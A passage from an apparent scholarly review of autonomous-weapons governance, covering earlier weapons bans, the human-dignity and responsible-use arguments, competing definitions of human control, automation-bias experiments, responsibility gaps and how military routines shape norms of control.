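| Characteristic harm | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | Deaths from unexploded bomblets after a war | None |
| Legal principle at stake | Unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Distinction | Distinction, which a better machine might satisfy |
| Outcome | CCW protocol, 1995 | Separate treaty, 1997 | Separate treaty, 2008 | Talks continue |

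The ICRC won the ban on blinding lasers quietly, holding four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 without publicly shaming anyone. The United States initially opposed the ban, but it adopted a policy of not using such weapons and then secured a narrow text that covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, which left laser rangefinders legal.

States agreed to ban blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle. The scholar Denise Garcia, who argues for what she calls preventive security governance, wants governments to do the same with autonomous weapons by extending existing law before the harm occurs. The laser precedent only partly supports her argument, because blinding lasers had hardly any military value, so governments gave up little. Armed forces expect much more from autonomous weapons, which can fight without a radio link and without waiting for a human command.

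Landmines are a better test because generals considered them indispensable. Campaigners gathered data from field hospitals, published photographs of victims and promoted studies that disputed the mines' military value. When the CCW produced only restrictions, Canada led separate talks that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to governments that supported a ban. The talks finished in 14 months. Opponents of cluster munitions then argued that unexploded bomblets were effectively landmines, and Norway took that issue out of the CCW as well.

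According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, campaigners in both cases gave up on the CCW after one failed attempt, while opponents of autonomous weapons persisted through two review cycles. They have since stayed through the end of a third cycle.

Rosert and Sauer trace much of the difficulty of banning autonomous weapons to the weapons themselves. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any system, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive wound, and campaigners had no photographs of victims. The name "killer robots" attracted press coverage but sounded like science fiction, which allowed opponents to call regulation premature.

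They also thought the campaign had too few supporters and no influential government to lead it. That has partly changed. Far more states now want binding rules on autonomous weapons than the 25 that backed the declaration on cluster munitions before Norway's talks. In 2020 Austria was the only EU member calling for a treaty, but by 2026 Belgium and Ireland had joined it. No treaty is in sight yet, so a shortage of supporters was probably not the main obstacle.

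Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners ask for a positive duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban, because a duty does not require anyone to define a class of forbidden objects. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, calls such regulation difficult but feasible. The proposed duty has made more progress than their other recommendations, as the CCW experts' elements of September 2026 include a requirement of control and human judgement. They also suggested that the CCW decide by majority vote, which the convention does not strictly rule out, but its parties kept to consensus in November. Campaigners accept that they must adapt. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) offers them new strategies on messages, partners and tactics for what its subtitle calls "challenging times".

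### The argument from human dignity

Their remaining recommendation concerned the moral case, which Rosert and Sauer had set out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* in 2019. Campaigners' most prominent objection was that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer shared this worry but thought it a poor basis for a ban. The objection would no longer hold if engineers built a machine that could make the distinction well enough. The objection also implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares civilians, and it might lead only to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas.

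Some supporters of a ban argue that a machine has no conception of what it means to take a life, so letting it kill reduces the victim to a data point. On this view, the wrong is the same whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian, and making the weapon more accurate does not remove it.

Rosert and Sauer answered several objections to the dignity argument. Some critics complain that dignity is vague. Rosert and Sauer replied that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are also vague, yet the law relies on them. Other critics say that victims are equally dead whether a person or a machine killed them. Rosert and Sauer replied that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society that hands killing to machines no longer bears the moral burden of it. They conceded that dignity carries less weight in the CCW, which deals with humanitarian law, but expected it to persuade states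 in the General Assembly.

The point about society is the more convincing half of Rosert and Sauer's second reply. A soldier hit by a distant artillery shell is also anonymous to the gunner, and most people do not think artillery violates dignity in itself. Rosert and Sauer could say that the gunner at least decided to fire at that place. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so they would need to explain how closely a human decision must be tied to a particular death.

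The argument also applies beyond autonomous weapons. If dignity requires a considered human decision, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender does not meet the requirement. And if machines turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, anyone who rejected them on grounds of dignity would have to accept the extra deaths. They could avoid this only by insisting that machines will never be that good, which would reopen the technical dispute that Rosert and Sauer wanted to leave behind.

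### The case for responsible use

In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt defend the responsible use of military AI and oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. They argue that military AI can make attacks more selective and accurate, and can leave a clearer record of who did what. They say a ban would delay these benefits, stop researchers from gathering the data needed to make autonomous systems trustworthy, and stall diplomacy because nobody can define what it covers. They also expect some governments to develop the weapons in secret and militias to ignore the rules. They quote Rosert and Sauer's finding that the campaign for a ban copied earlier campaigns, but conclude from it that a ban is the wrong goal. They instead propose 11 ethical principles, drawing on those for civilian AI.

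Their claim about accuracy may be true of each strike even if the total number of mistakes in a war rises. Suppose analysts misidentify one target in ten, and software cuts this to one in twenty. An army that carries out ten strikes a week would then make one mistake every two weeks instead of one every week. But if the software also finds enough targets for a hundred strikes a week, the army would make five mistakes a week. The effect on civilians therefore depends on both the software's error rate and how commanders use the time it saves.

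Galliott and colleagues also rely on their view that democratic armed forces test new technology thoroughly before adopting it. But Abraham's account of Lavender suggests that testing a program does not ensure that officers will use it carefully.

A second defence is that existing law suffices because humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, and that new norms might only distract from enforcing it. Sweijs and Romansky report this view and the usual reply, that commanders still need to know how existing rules apply to the new tools. Some manufacturers want the same guidance. At the summit in The Hague, Petter Bedoire, the chief technology officer of the Swedish arms company Saab, complained that humanitarian law "is not precise enough".

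*The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, a 2023 article by Herwin Meerveld and colleagues, argues that the debate had focused on autonomous weapons and neglected software that could help officers at every step of planning, where human weaknesses also cause harm. A tired planner might overlook a hospital on a map. If the army had a reliable program that would have flagged the hospital but chose not to run it, the army would struggle to show that it had taken feasible precautions.

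This is a strong argument for programs that check decisions people were already making, but a much weaker one for software that generates new targets. It is not an argument against banning autonomous weapons, because a state could sign such a ban and still give its planners a program that checks their decisions.

### When not to use AI

Critics object that the phrase "responsible use" presupposes an answer to the most important question, which is whether militaries should use AI at all. In Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on military AI, described the reasoning she encountered at the Hague summit, that military AI is here to stay and states must therefore find responsible ways to use it. She thinks the phrase's vagueness lets each government decide what counts as responsible and encourages officials to call their own side's systems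 responsible and their rivals' irresponsible. As a result, national codes of conduct look like an adequate substitute for law.

At the same summit, Elke Schwarz said that responsible AI should include considering when not to use AI at all, especially in decisions about life and death. She later told Computer Weekly that government delegates had been excited, if slightly nervous, about military AI, and that only one, from the Philippines, had spoken about what it could do for peace.

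Jens Hälterlein, a sociologist of security technology, examined an attempt to build responsibility into a weapon. His chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) concerns a simulator for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to link combat aircraft with drones. In a simulated mission to destroy enemy air defences, the software marks two vehicles on an aerial image as targets, with 83 and 79 per cent confidence. It identifies one as a Russian SA-22 air defence vehicle and outlines the gun and radar that led to this identification. The operator can open further information before confirming a target.

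Hälterlein doubts that this makes the operator truly responsible. An operator who checks every vehicle loses the speed that justified using the software, and one who skips the checks has to trust the software blindly. The outlines around the gun and radar do not explain why the software classified those shapes as a gun and a radar. On a busy street, the software would have to filter the vehicles first, and it would mark harmless ones as targets if its threshold were low or miss real targets if it were high. He asks whether a conscientious soldier should refuse to press either button, though he doubts that individual refusals would stop the weapons from spreading.

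His evidence consists of an interface and a constructed scenario, and includes no measurements of how operators behave. The designers could fairly reply that engineers build demonstrators to find such faults, and that even a slow check of two marked vehicles may be quicker than searching the whole image by eye.

Defenders' more general answer to the critics is that any condition a system can fail is also a rule about when not to use it. If a weapon must pass a legal review, the army may not field one that fails. The critics' best response is to ask for examples of such refusals. Google once provided one. After its staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It dropped that list in 2025, as an organisation can do with any refusal it imposes on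 itself.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The two-tier proposal would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to Opinio Juris, many states in the CCW were converging on it by March 2023, though India, Israel, Russia and Turkey opposed it. The UN Secretary-General has also called for a treaty with this two-tier structure. The proposal offers campaigners a prohibition and defenders of responsible use a long list of conditions.

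Supporters of the two-tier approach can agree on its structure because they have not agreed on which weapons to prohibit. Under the version discussed in March 2023, states would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already illegal, so this tier would mostly confirm existing law. In 2021, the ICRC recommended a broader prohibition that would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area and duration of use.

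The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. Both versions place it in the regulated tier, although the ICRC's proposal would require its users to limit where and for how long it operates. The law-based version would permit a gun that recognises soldiers and shoots them as they cross a strip of land with no civilians in it, if it works reliably. The ICRC's version would prohibit the same gun because it targets people.

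The dignity argument, unlike the older argument about civilians, supports the ICRC's position on the gun. But it also makes the Harpy hard to justify, because the radars it attacks often have crews, who may be killed too. A government that accepts the ICRC's position therefore needs another reason for treating people inside a military object differently from people in the open. It might argue that machines recognise radars far more reliably than they recognise soldiers who are trying to surrender.

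The laser protocol is an encouraging precedent for this structure because it prohibited one kind of laser and left the others in service. But it defined the prohibited kind by the designer's purpose, whereas the CCW's experts now look at what a system can do. The prohibited tier could therefore include weapons that armies already own, which gives those armies a reason to keep it narrow.

### Do the two frames compete?

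Nadibaidze argues that talk of responsible AI undermines efforts to write binding rules, while Galliott and colleagues say that calls for a ban have delayed work on military ethics. Neither claim fits the record well. The Pentagon, NATO and the REAIM states all adopted their responsible AI principles while the campaign for a ban was at its most active, and support for binding rules remained broad as those principles spread. This evidence is crude because nobody can observe what governments would have done if only one of the two approaches had existed.

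The voluntary code that the United States offered the CCW in 2021 competed with a treaty, but Austria has backed both the Pathways and treaty negotiations. The conditions in the REAIM texts, such as legal review, testing and training, could also go almost unchanged into the part of a treaty that regulates weapons it doesn't ban. The two frames reinforce each other on the conditions for using weapons and compete mainly over whether any weapon should be banned.

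Voluntary measures helped earlier bans. Belgium outlawed landmines at home before there was a treaty, and the US policy of not using blinding lasers prepared the way for the protocol banning them. Both governments first gave up a weapon themselves, which put them in a good position to ask others to do the same. The endorsers of the REAIM declarations have not given up any weapon. The closest they came was a promise they made in Seoul about nuclear weapons, which they did not repeat.

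## What human control means and when it fails

Governments that disagree about banning autonomous weapons mostly agree that a person should stay in charge of the use of force. They describe that person's role differently, so an officer who satisfies one description may not satisfy another. All the descriptions depend on people overruling a machine when it is wrong, and political scientists have begun to measure how often people do this.

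### Control, judgement and agency

The campaigning group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013. It chose the word "meaningful" to exclude a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, because such a person adds nothing to the decision. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed the requirements for meaningful control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user must have accurate information about the goal, the system and the surroundings. A person must be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

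This is a demanding standard for an officer with a list of recommended targets. She would need to know roughly why the software had picked each name, who else was likely to be in the building, and have enough time to refuse. But Roff and Moyes did not say how predictable a system must be or how much time is enough, so two governments could endorse the phrase and still train their officers very differently.

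The American formula is looser. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing of each system, and training and doctrine for its use. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the US government said that the appropriate level is not fixed and that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon whose behaviour she understands.

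On this reading, a crew could launch a weapon into an area where jamming will cut its radio link, and the commander would still have exercised judgement. An article in War on the Rocks defends the approach, arguing that talk of "loops" implies continuous supervision, which even existing conventional weapons lack. No one can recall an unguided rocket after launch. The article also points out that the directive sets rules for autonomous weapons but prohibits no type of them.

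The directive applies only to weapons, so decision support systems such as Lavender seem to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

The 2023 wording of the American directive may already be out of date. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, CSIS reports, a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The deadline for the update fell in early September.

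Senators want to put the phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill from June 2026 that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Responsibility differs from judgement, since an officer can be responsible for an attack she barely considered. Draft legislation from the U.S. Senate (2026) with similar wording would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable and to ensure "continuous and rigorous human oversight". An army that fully pursued the first aim would soon have more autonomous systems than its officers could continuously oversee.

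Ingvild Bode also dislikes the language of loops, but for a different reason. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she argues that it directs attention to the end of the process, when much has already been settled. By the time an officer sees a name on a screen, other people have chosen the training data, decided what counts as a sign of membership in a militant group, and set the score at which the software flags a person. Bode prefers the term "human agency", meaning the capacity to make choices and act. In 2025, she, Anna Nadibaidze, Tom Watts and Qiaochu Zhang applied the idea across a system's life cycle, from research and development through testing and use to evaluation and retirement.

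Bode uses the term "distributed agency" for the way a person and a machine shape a decision together. Some working arrangements leave more of the decision to the person than others. She criticises military planners who divide tasks into those that humans do better and those that machines do better, as if the two could simply be added together. If an army replaces a lookout with a sensor, the lookout may then have to watch a screen on which nothing happens for hours, which people do badly.

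Her approach identifies choices that the other two formulas can miss, but it is harder to turn into a rule. A lawyer can ask whether an officer had time to refuse a target, but it is much less clear how to establish that a six-year project with several contractors preserved enough human agency. The most workable version is probably a separate check at each stage, with a named person who can halt the project there.

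| Formula | What the operator needs | An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | An understanding of the system and the surroundings, and time to judge and intervene | Very likely fails |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Training, a tested system, and as much judgement as the context requires | Could pass if speed mattered, though the directive covers only weapons |
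| Human agency across the life cycle | A real choice, which depends on earlier choices by designers, testers and commanders | Probably fails, and the cause may lie years earlier |

Other allies use their own wording. Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", and according to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, Australia's coalition partners have three policy wordings among them. In a joint operation, an officer working under one of them might pass a target to a pilot working under another. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, concludes that governments now widely recognise human control as a principle but have not made clear what quality of control it requires.

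### What the person is there to do

Some of the vagueness comes from treating human involvement as a single thing. In 2023 the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued that lawmakers often put a human into an automated process without deciding what the human is for. They identified several possible roles. Five matter most in war, and each needs something different:

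- Correcting errors. The person must have information that did not come from the machine, and time to compare the two.
- Stopping a failure. She needs a warning that something is wrong and a switch that works, and she has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens.
- Slowing a decision. She needs little more than the right to take her time.
- Carrying responsibility. She must have enough knowledge and authority for it to be fair to blame her.
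- Protecting dignity. She has to think about the particular person whom the strike would kill, even if the machine's recommendation is correct.

An arrangement that suits one of these jobs may be useless for another. The sailor supervising an automatic gun can stop it if it malfunctions, but he cannot check each incoming object before the gun fires. Requiring two officers to sign every strike order slows the decision, but does nothing to correct errors if both officers rely on the same screen.

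The dispute between the Pentagon's formula and Article 36's is partly about which of these purposes of human control matters. A commander who understands a weapon and decides where to launch it can be responsible for the attack. But if dignity requires that a person consider each particular death, she cannot protect the dignity of someone the weapon kills an hour later.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

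Human reviewers "in the loop" can differ widely in how many errors they catch. In a hypothetical case, software recommends 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 2 wrong targets through, while one who catches 20 per cent lets 8 through. In either case, a defence minister could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

Catching errors reduces the number of approved targets and usually takes longer. Suppose the careful reviewer also rejects 9 of the 90 correct recommendations. He then approves 83 targets, of which 2 are wrong. If his colleague rejects only the 2 errors he notices, he approves 98 targets, of which 8 are wrong. A commander who measures success by the number of approved targets will prefer the colleague, who is probably also faster. At 20 seconds per target, the colleague would finish the list in just over half an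 hour, while a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 17 hours.

Better software can also weaken human review. Suppose engineers improve the program until only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, and the careful reviewer, who now almost never sees a mistake, relaxes and catches only 20 per cent of them. On average, 0.8 wrong targets per 100 recommendations now get through, fewer than the 2 he let through when he was paying attention. The army has gained overall if his job is to correct errors, although he contributes very little. But if he is there to carry responsibility or protect dignity, he is no longer doing his job, however good the results are.

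### Experiments on automation bias

How much reviewers catch in practice is an empirical question. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control a system meaningfully. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Automation bias also varies in degree. An officer may carelessly never open the file that contradicts the software, or may read it and follow the software anyway, trusting it more than the evidence.

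The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both mistakes have contributed to deaths in air defence. Misplaced reliance on Patriot missile batteries contributed to deaths in 2003, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding their combat system's correct identification of it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

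Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things about the recommendation:

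- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- whether the recommendation was correct.

These made eight conditions, and in a ninth participants received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. As they expected, people with scores in the middle of the range were the most likely to change their answer after advice from AI. They had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

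People also relied more on advisers who had been tested more, and those who did well in the practice rounds relied less on any adviser. More than a quarter of those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent of those who got every round right.

The curve measures reliance on AI rather than bias, because it counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The drop to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people judged the advice better, or just that they were more stubborn. Another result supports the first explanation. Among participants who did poorly in practice, those with more AI background used AI advice more accurately, and their accuracy rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

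Few participants were at the top of the range, however, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. The average participant got just over half of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy. Taking advice is often sensible for someone at that level. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that later studies test other military tasks and the professionals who perform them.

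Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, took up the second suggestion. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

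The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the rates roughly double when the rounds with correct advice are excluded. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The true difference may be greater, because the cadets probably started with more right answers to give up. They had scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

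Kahn and colleagues' finding on algorithm aversion is less convincing. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. But if only half of the advice was correct, those figures would mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who kept their answer because the algorithm agreed with it. They also acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

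Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot prove what caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets' training, which includes instruction in AI, could explain it, but so could the academy's selection of students. The civilians had also taken the survey three years earlier, and most of them were not American.

Cadets were also about equally willing to follow an algorithm and a human analyst. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, so they were distinguished by their attention to the adviser's record rather than by a special wariness of machines. This is a good habit, but it makes their judgement depend on whoever writes the test report. If the report exaggerated a system's reliability, careful officers might be the most likely to act on it.

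Both experiments probably make the reviewer's task look easier than it is. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but software that generates targets shows an officer the recommendation first, so she may have no view of her own to compare it with. Participants could also check an aircraft's tail against a guide, whereas an officer can't settle from a screen whether a man belongs to a militant group. No one in the experiments was in danger. The advice was also wrong half the time, so participants had little reason to become complacent. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

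Some researchers conclude that the main danger is in how people use the technology. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the primary risks come from the technology itself or from growing autonomy. This is a useful warning against judging a system only by how autonomous it is, but it becomes misleading if taken further, because engineers and commanders decide how many recommendations reach each officer and how the screen presents them. If most officers approve nearly everything under those conditions, training them better is unlikely to be enough.

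### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Another argument suggests that AI will make people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment*, published in *International Security* in 2022, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat AI as a cheap way of making predictions. They define prediction as filling in missing information from data, such as estimating whether a vehicle under a tarpaulin is a missile launcher. A decision also requires judgement, which means deciding what matters and how much. When one good becomes cheaper, demand rises for the goods people use with it, so cheap prediction should make good data and human judgement more valuable.

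Suppose the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. A commander needs more than that figure to decide whether to attack. A one-in-ten chance of error may be far too high if the vehicle stands beside a school, but she might accept the same risk if intelligence suggests that the launcher is about to fire on a city.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are good and people agree on what they want, as may be true of scheduling truck maintenance. If the aim is clear but the data are poor, armies will be tempted to automate too early. If the aim is in dispute, people have to remain involved. In combat, the data tend to be poor and the aims difficult, and the enemy has an incentive to make the data worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore doubt that machines will soon replace commanders.

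Their argument is about the value of judgement, and it does not follow that armies will supply more of it. A headquarters whose software produces ten times as many recommendations needs more judgement. If it has the same number of officers, each target gets less. The headquarters might eventually hire or train more people, but wars are often short compared with the time it takes to train a good targeting officer.

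A commander can also make a single judgement that is then applied thousands of times. If she decides that officers may act on any name the software scores above a certain level, she has made a moral choice about everyone above that level without looking at any of them. Kahn and colleagues think something like this happened with Lavender. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they write that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted. This does not disprove what Abraham's source said about his own work. But if they are right, the most important human decision came well before any officer looked at a name, which supports Bode's case for looking at the whole life cycle.

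Bode's work also casts doubt on whether anyone can cleanly separate prediction from judgement. To train software to predict who is a militant, someone must first label examples, which means deciding whether a militant group's cook or accountant counts as one. The officer who receives the prediction usually doesn't know that it depends on that decision.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

It may be unfair to blame a person for what a machine does if they have little control over it. In *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could leave no one to blame. He imagined an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, an act that would make a human pilot a war criminal.

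Sparrow considered each candidate for blame. The programmers might have warned that the system could make choices they did not foresee, as any system that learns from experience will. The commander ordered the mission, but the more the machine decides for itself, the less those decisions are hers. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone to be justly responsible for deaths, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

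The usual reply is that the commander and the state remain answerable. A commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be blamed for taking that risk. A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no individual was at fault, and it may owe compensation. The CCW's experts endorsed part of this reply in 2019, when they agreed that people must retain responsibility because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

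This answers Sparrow on compensation but only partly on blame. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who used a lawfully reviewed and well-tested weapon in good faith may have committed no crime, even if a pilot would have gone to prison for doing what the weapon did. Defenders can fairly say that war already involves many wrongful deaths for which no one is guilty, as when a soldier makes an honest mistake about a target. But in the attack on the surrendering column, the machine would have attacked exactly the people it selected, so the attack would not be that kind of mistake.

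Decision support systems pose almost the opposite danger, because there is always a named officer who gave the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which he had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. An officer who approved a wrong target in 20 seconds, using a score he could not examine, is formally accountable. But punishing him would not hold to account the people who set his quota, chose the threshold or bought the software. Under the American and REAIM texts, humans remain responsible, but this works only if armies give the responsible person the means to refuse.

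### Why a machine cannot take the blame

Sparrow said little about whether a machine could itself be responsible. The political theorist Toni Erskine explained in the *Review of International Studies* in 2024 why current machines cannot be. She defines a moral agent as one that can understand and reflect on what it does, weigh its reasons for doing it, and act on the result. We can expect such an agent to meet obligations and can blame it when it does not.

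A moral agent does not have to be human. Erskine has long argued that most states and many formal organisations qualify, because they have procedures for gathering information, deciding, reviewing past conduct and changing their own rules. These bodies have no feelings or consciousness of their own, so she cannot dismiss machines just because they are not alive and has to identify what else they lack.

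Erskine's answer is "reflexive autonomy". An act is the machine's own only if the machine can examine the instructions that people gave it, revise them for its own reasons, and choose to do otherwise. The Phalanx gun, which its makers call autonomous, falls short because it only reacts according to its programming. A program that rewrote its own code to pursue a goal that people had set would presumably fall short too. Erskine takes no position on whether any machine will ever meet the standard.

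She worries more about people who already treat machines as moral agents. In one military test, a robot built to clear mines by stepping on them lost its legs one after another and kept dragging itself forward, until the colonel in charge stopped the exercise as inhumane. If even a crude machine can seem to suffer, people can easily believe that a sophisticated one makes decisions. An officer who believes that the software shares responsibility may feel less responsible, although no other moral agent has taken on any of that responsibility. The engineer Mary Cummings has called this distance between people and their actions a "moral buffer".

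Erskine's argument adds a moral problem to automation bias, which researchers usually treat as a source of error. An officer who defers to a machine may stop regarding the decision as her own, even when the machine is right. Erskine expects the same effect in governments that use AI to decide whether to go to war. No one has tested this effect as thoroughly as Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance. No lives were at stake in their experiment, so it could not show whether people feel less responsible for a killing that software recommended.

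Erskine thinks a weapon cannot be both autonomous and certain to obey the ethics of war, though some engineers hope to build one. An autonomous machine could depart from its programming for its own reasons, so it would also be able to break the rules of war. Without that ability, the machine would still be a tool, and its users would be responsible for what it did.

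## How military practice changes the accepted standard of control

No treaty specifies how much control a person must have over an attack, but armed forces decide this in practice when they design consoles, write drills and train crews. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that these choices gradually become the standard for judging whether control is sufficient. If they are right, diplomats debating human control in Geneva start from a standard that engineers and gun crews set decades ago.

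### From routine to standard

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, object that constructivists had concentrated on norms that people debate in public, such as human rights. They call these "fundamental norms", or shared ideas of what is lawful or morally right, and distinguish them from "procedural norms", which are shared ideas of what works within an organisation, such as how quickly a crew should fire. The political scientist Antje Wiener had already distinguished broad principles from standardised procedures, but she treated procedures as ways of carrying out the principles. Bode and Huelss think procedures can also shape the principles.

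A weapon can become a standard for acceptable control without anyone debating whether it should. In a hypothetical case, a navy buys an automatic gun to stop missiles. Engineers decide which steps the computer will perform and give the operator a switch that stops it. Instructors teach crews to trust the computer because hesitation could sink the ship. Crews repeat the drill on every exercise, and after 20 years no serving officer has known anything else. When someone later asks the government whether a new weapon leaves people enough control, officials compare it with the gun, which everybody accepts.

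Bode and Huelss use armed drones to explain how something useful can come to seem right. Drones appealed to the US military because they were effective and kept its own troops out of danger. The public also thinks a government ought to protect its soldiers, so keeping troops out of danger was a moral argument for drones as well as a military advantage. In a 2013 poll they cite, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets that the government considered a threat.

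Lawyers normally look for such changes in customary law, which arises when states behave consistently and believe the law requires or permits what they do. Bode and Huelss think this test misses most of what matters here. Few states own the most advanced weapons, and armies rarely express a legal opinion about how many seconds an operator should have. A routine can therefore shape expectations for years without becoming law.

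*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023, *European Journal of International Relations*) connects these routines with the UN talks. Bode argues that the people who design weapons, train crews and operate the weapons have together made a reduced human role seem "appropriate" and "normal". She finds that delegates in Geneva could have examined that standard but instead ignored existing weapons, treated autonomous weapons as a future problem, or held up existing weapons as models of good control.

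In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) describes two possible effects of military practice on humanitarian law. Governments might come to read the law in a way that fits what their armies routinely do. Or they might leave the law as it is while their armies follow a different standard, so that the law matters less and less.

Submarine warfare, which Bode and Huelss (2017) cite as a precedent, resembles the second possibility. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first getting its passengers and crew to safety. Germany, Britain and the United States all disregarded this rule in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it but did not base his sentence on it, partly because the British and American navies had done the same. The rule formally remained in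 force, but breaking it now had much lighter consequences.

### Air defence since the 1960s

Air defence is the oldest of the three cases that Bode has studied with colleagues. In the 1960s navies began to fear that low-flying missiles would arrive before a crew could react, and engineers gave more of the work to computers. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away hits the ship 50 seconds later. According to Bode, the Russian AK-630M and the French Crotale can track and target fully automatically, as the Phalanx can. The Crotale's operator has only a limited time to override the computer's choice of sensor. At least 89 states operate air defence systems with some automation.

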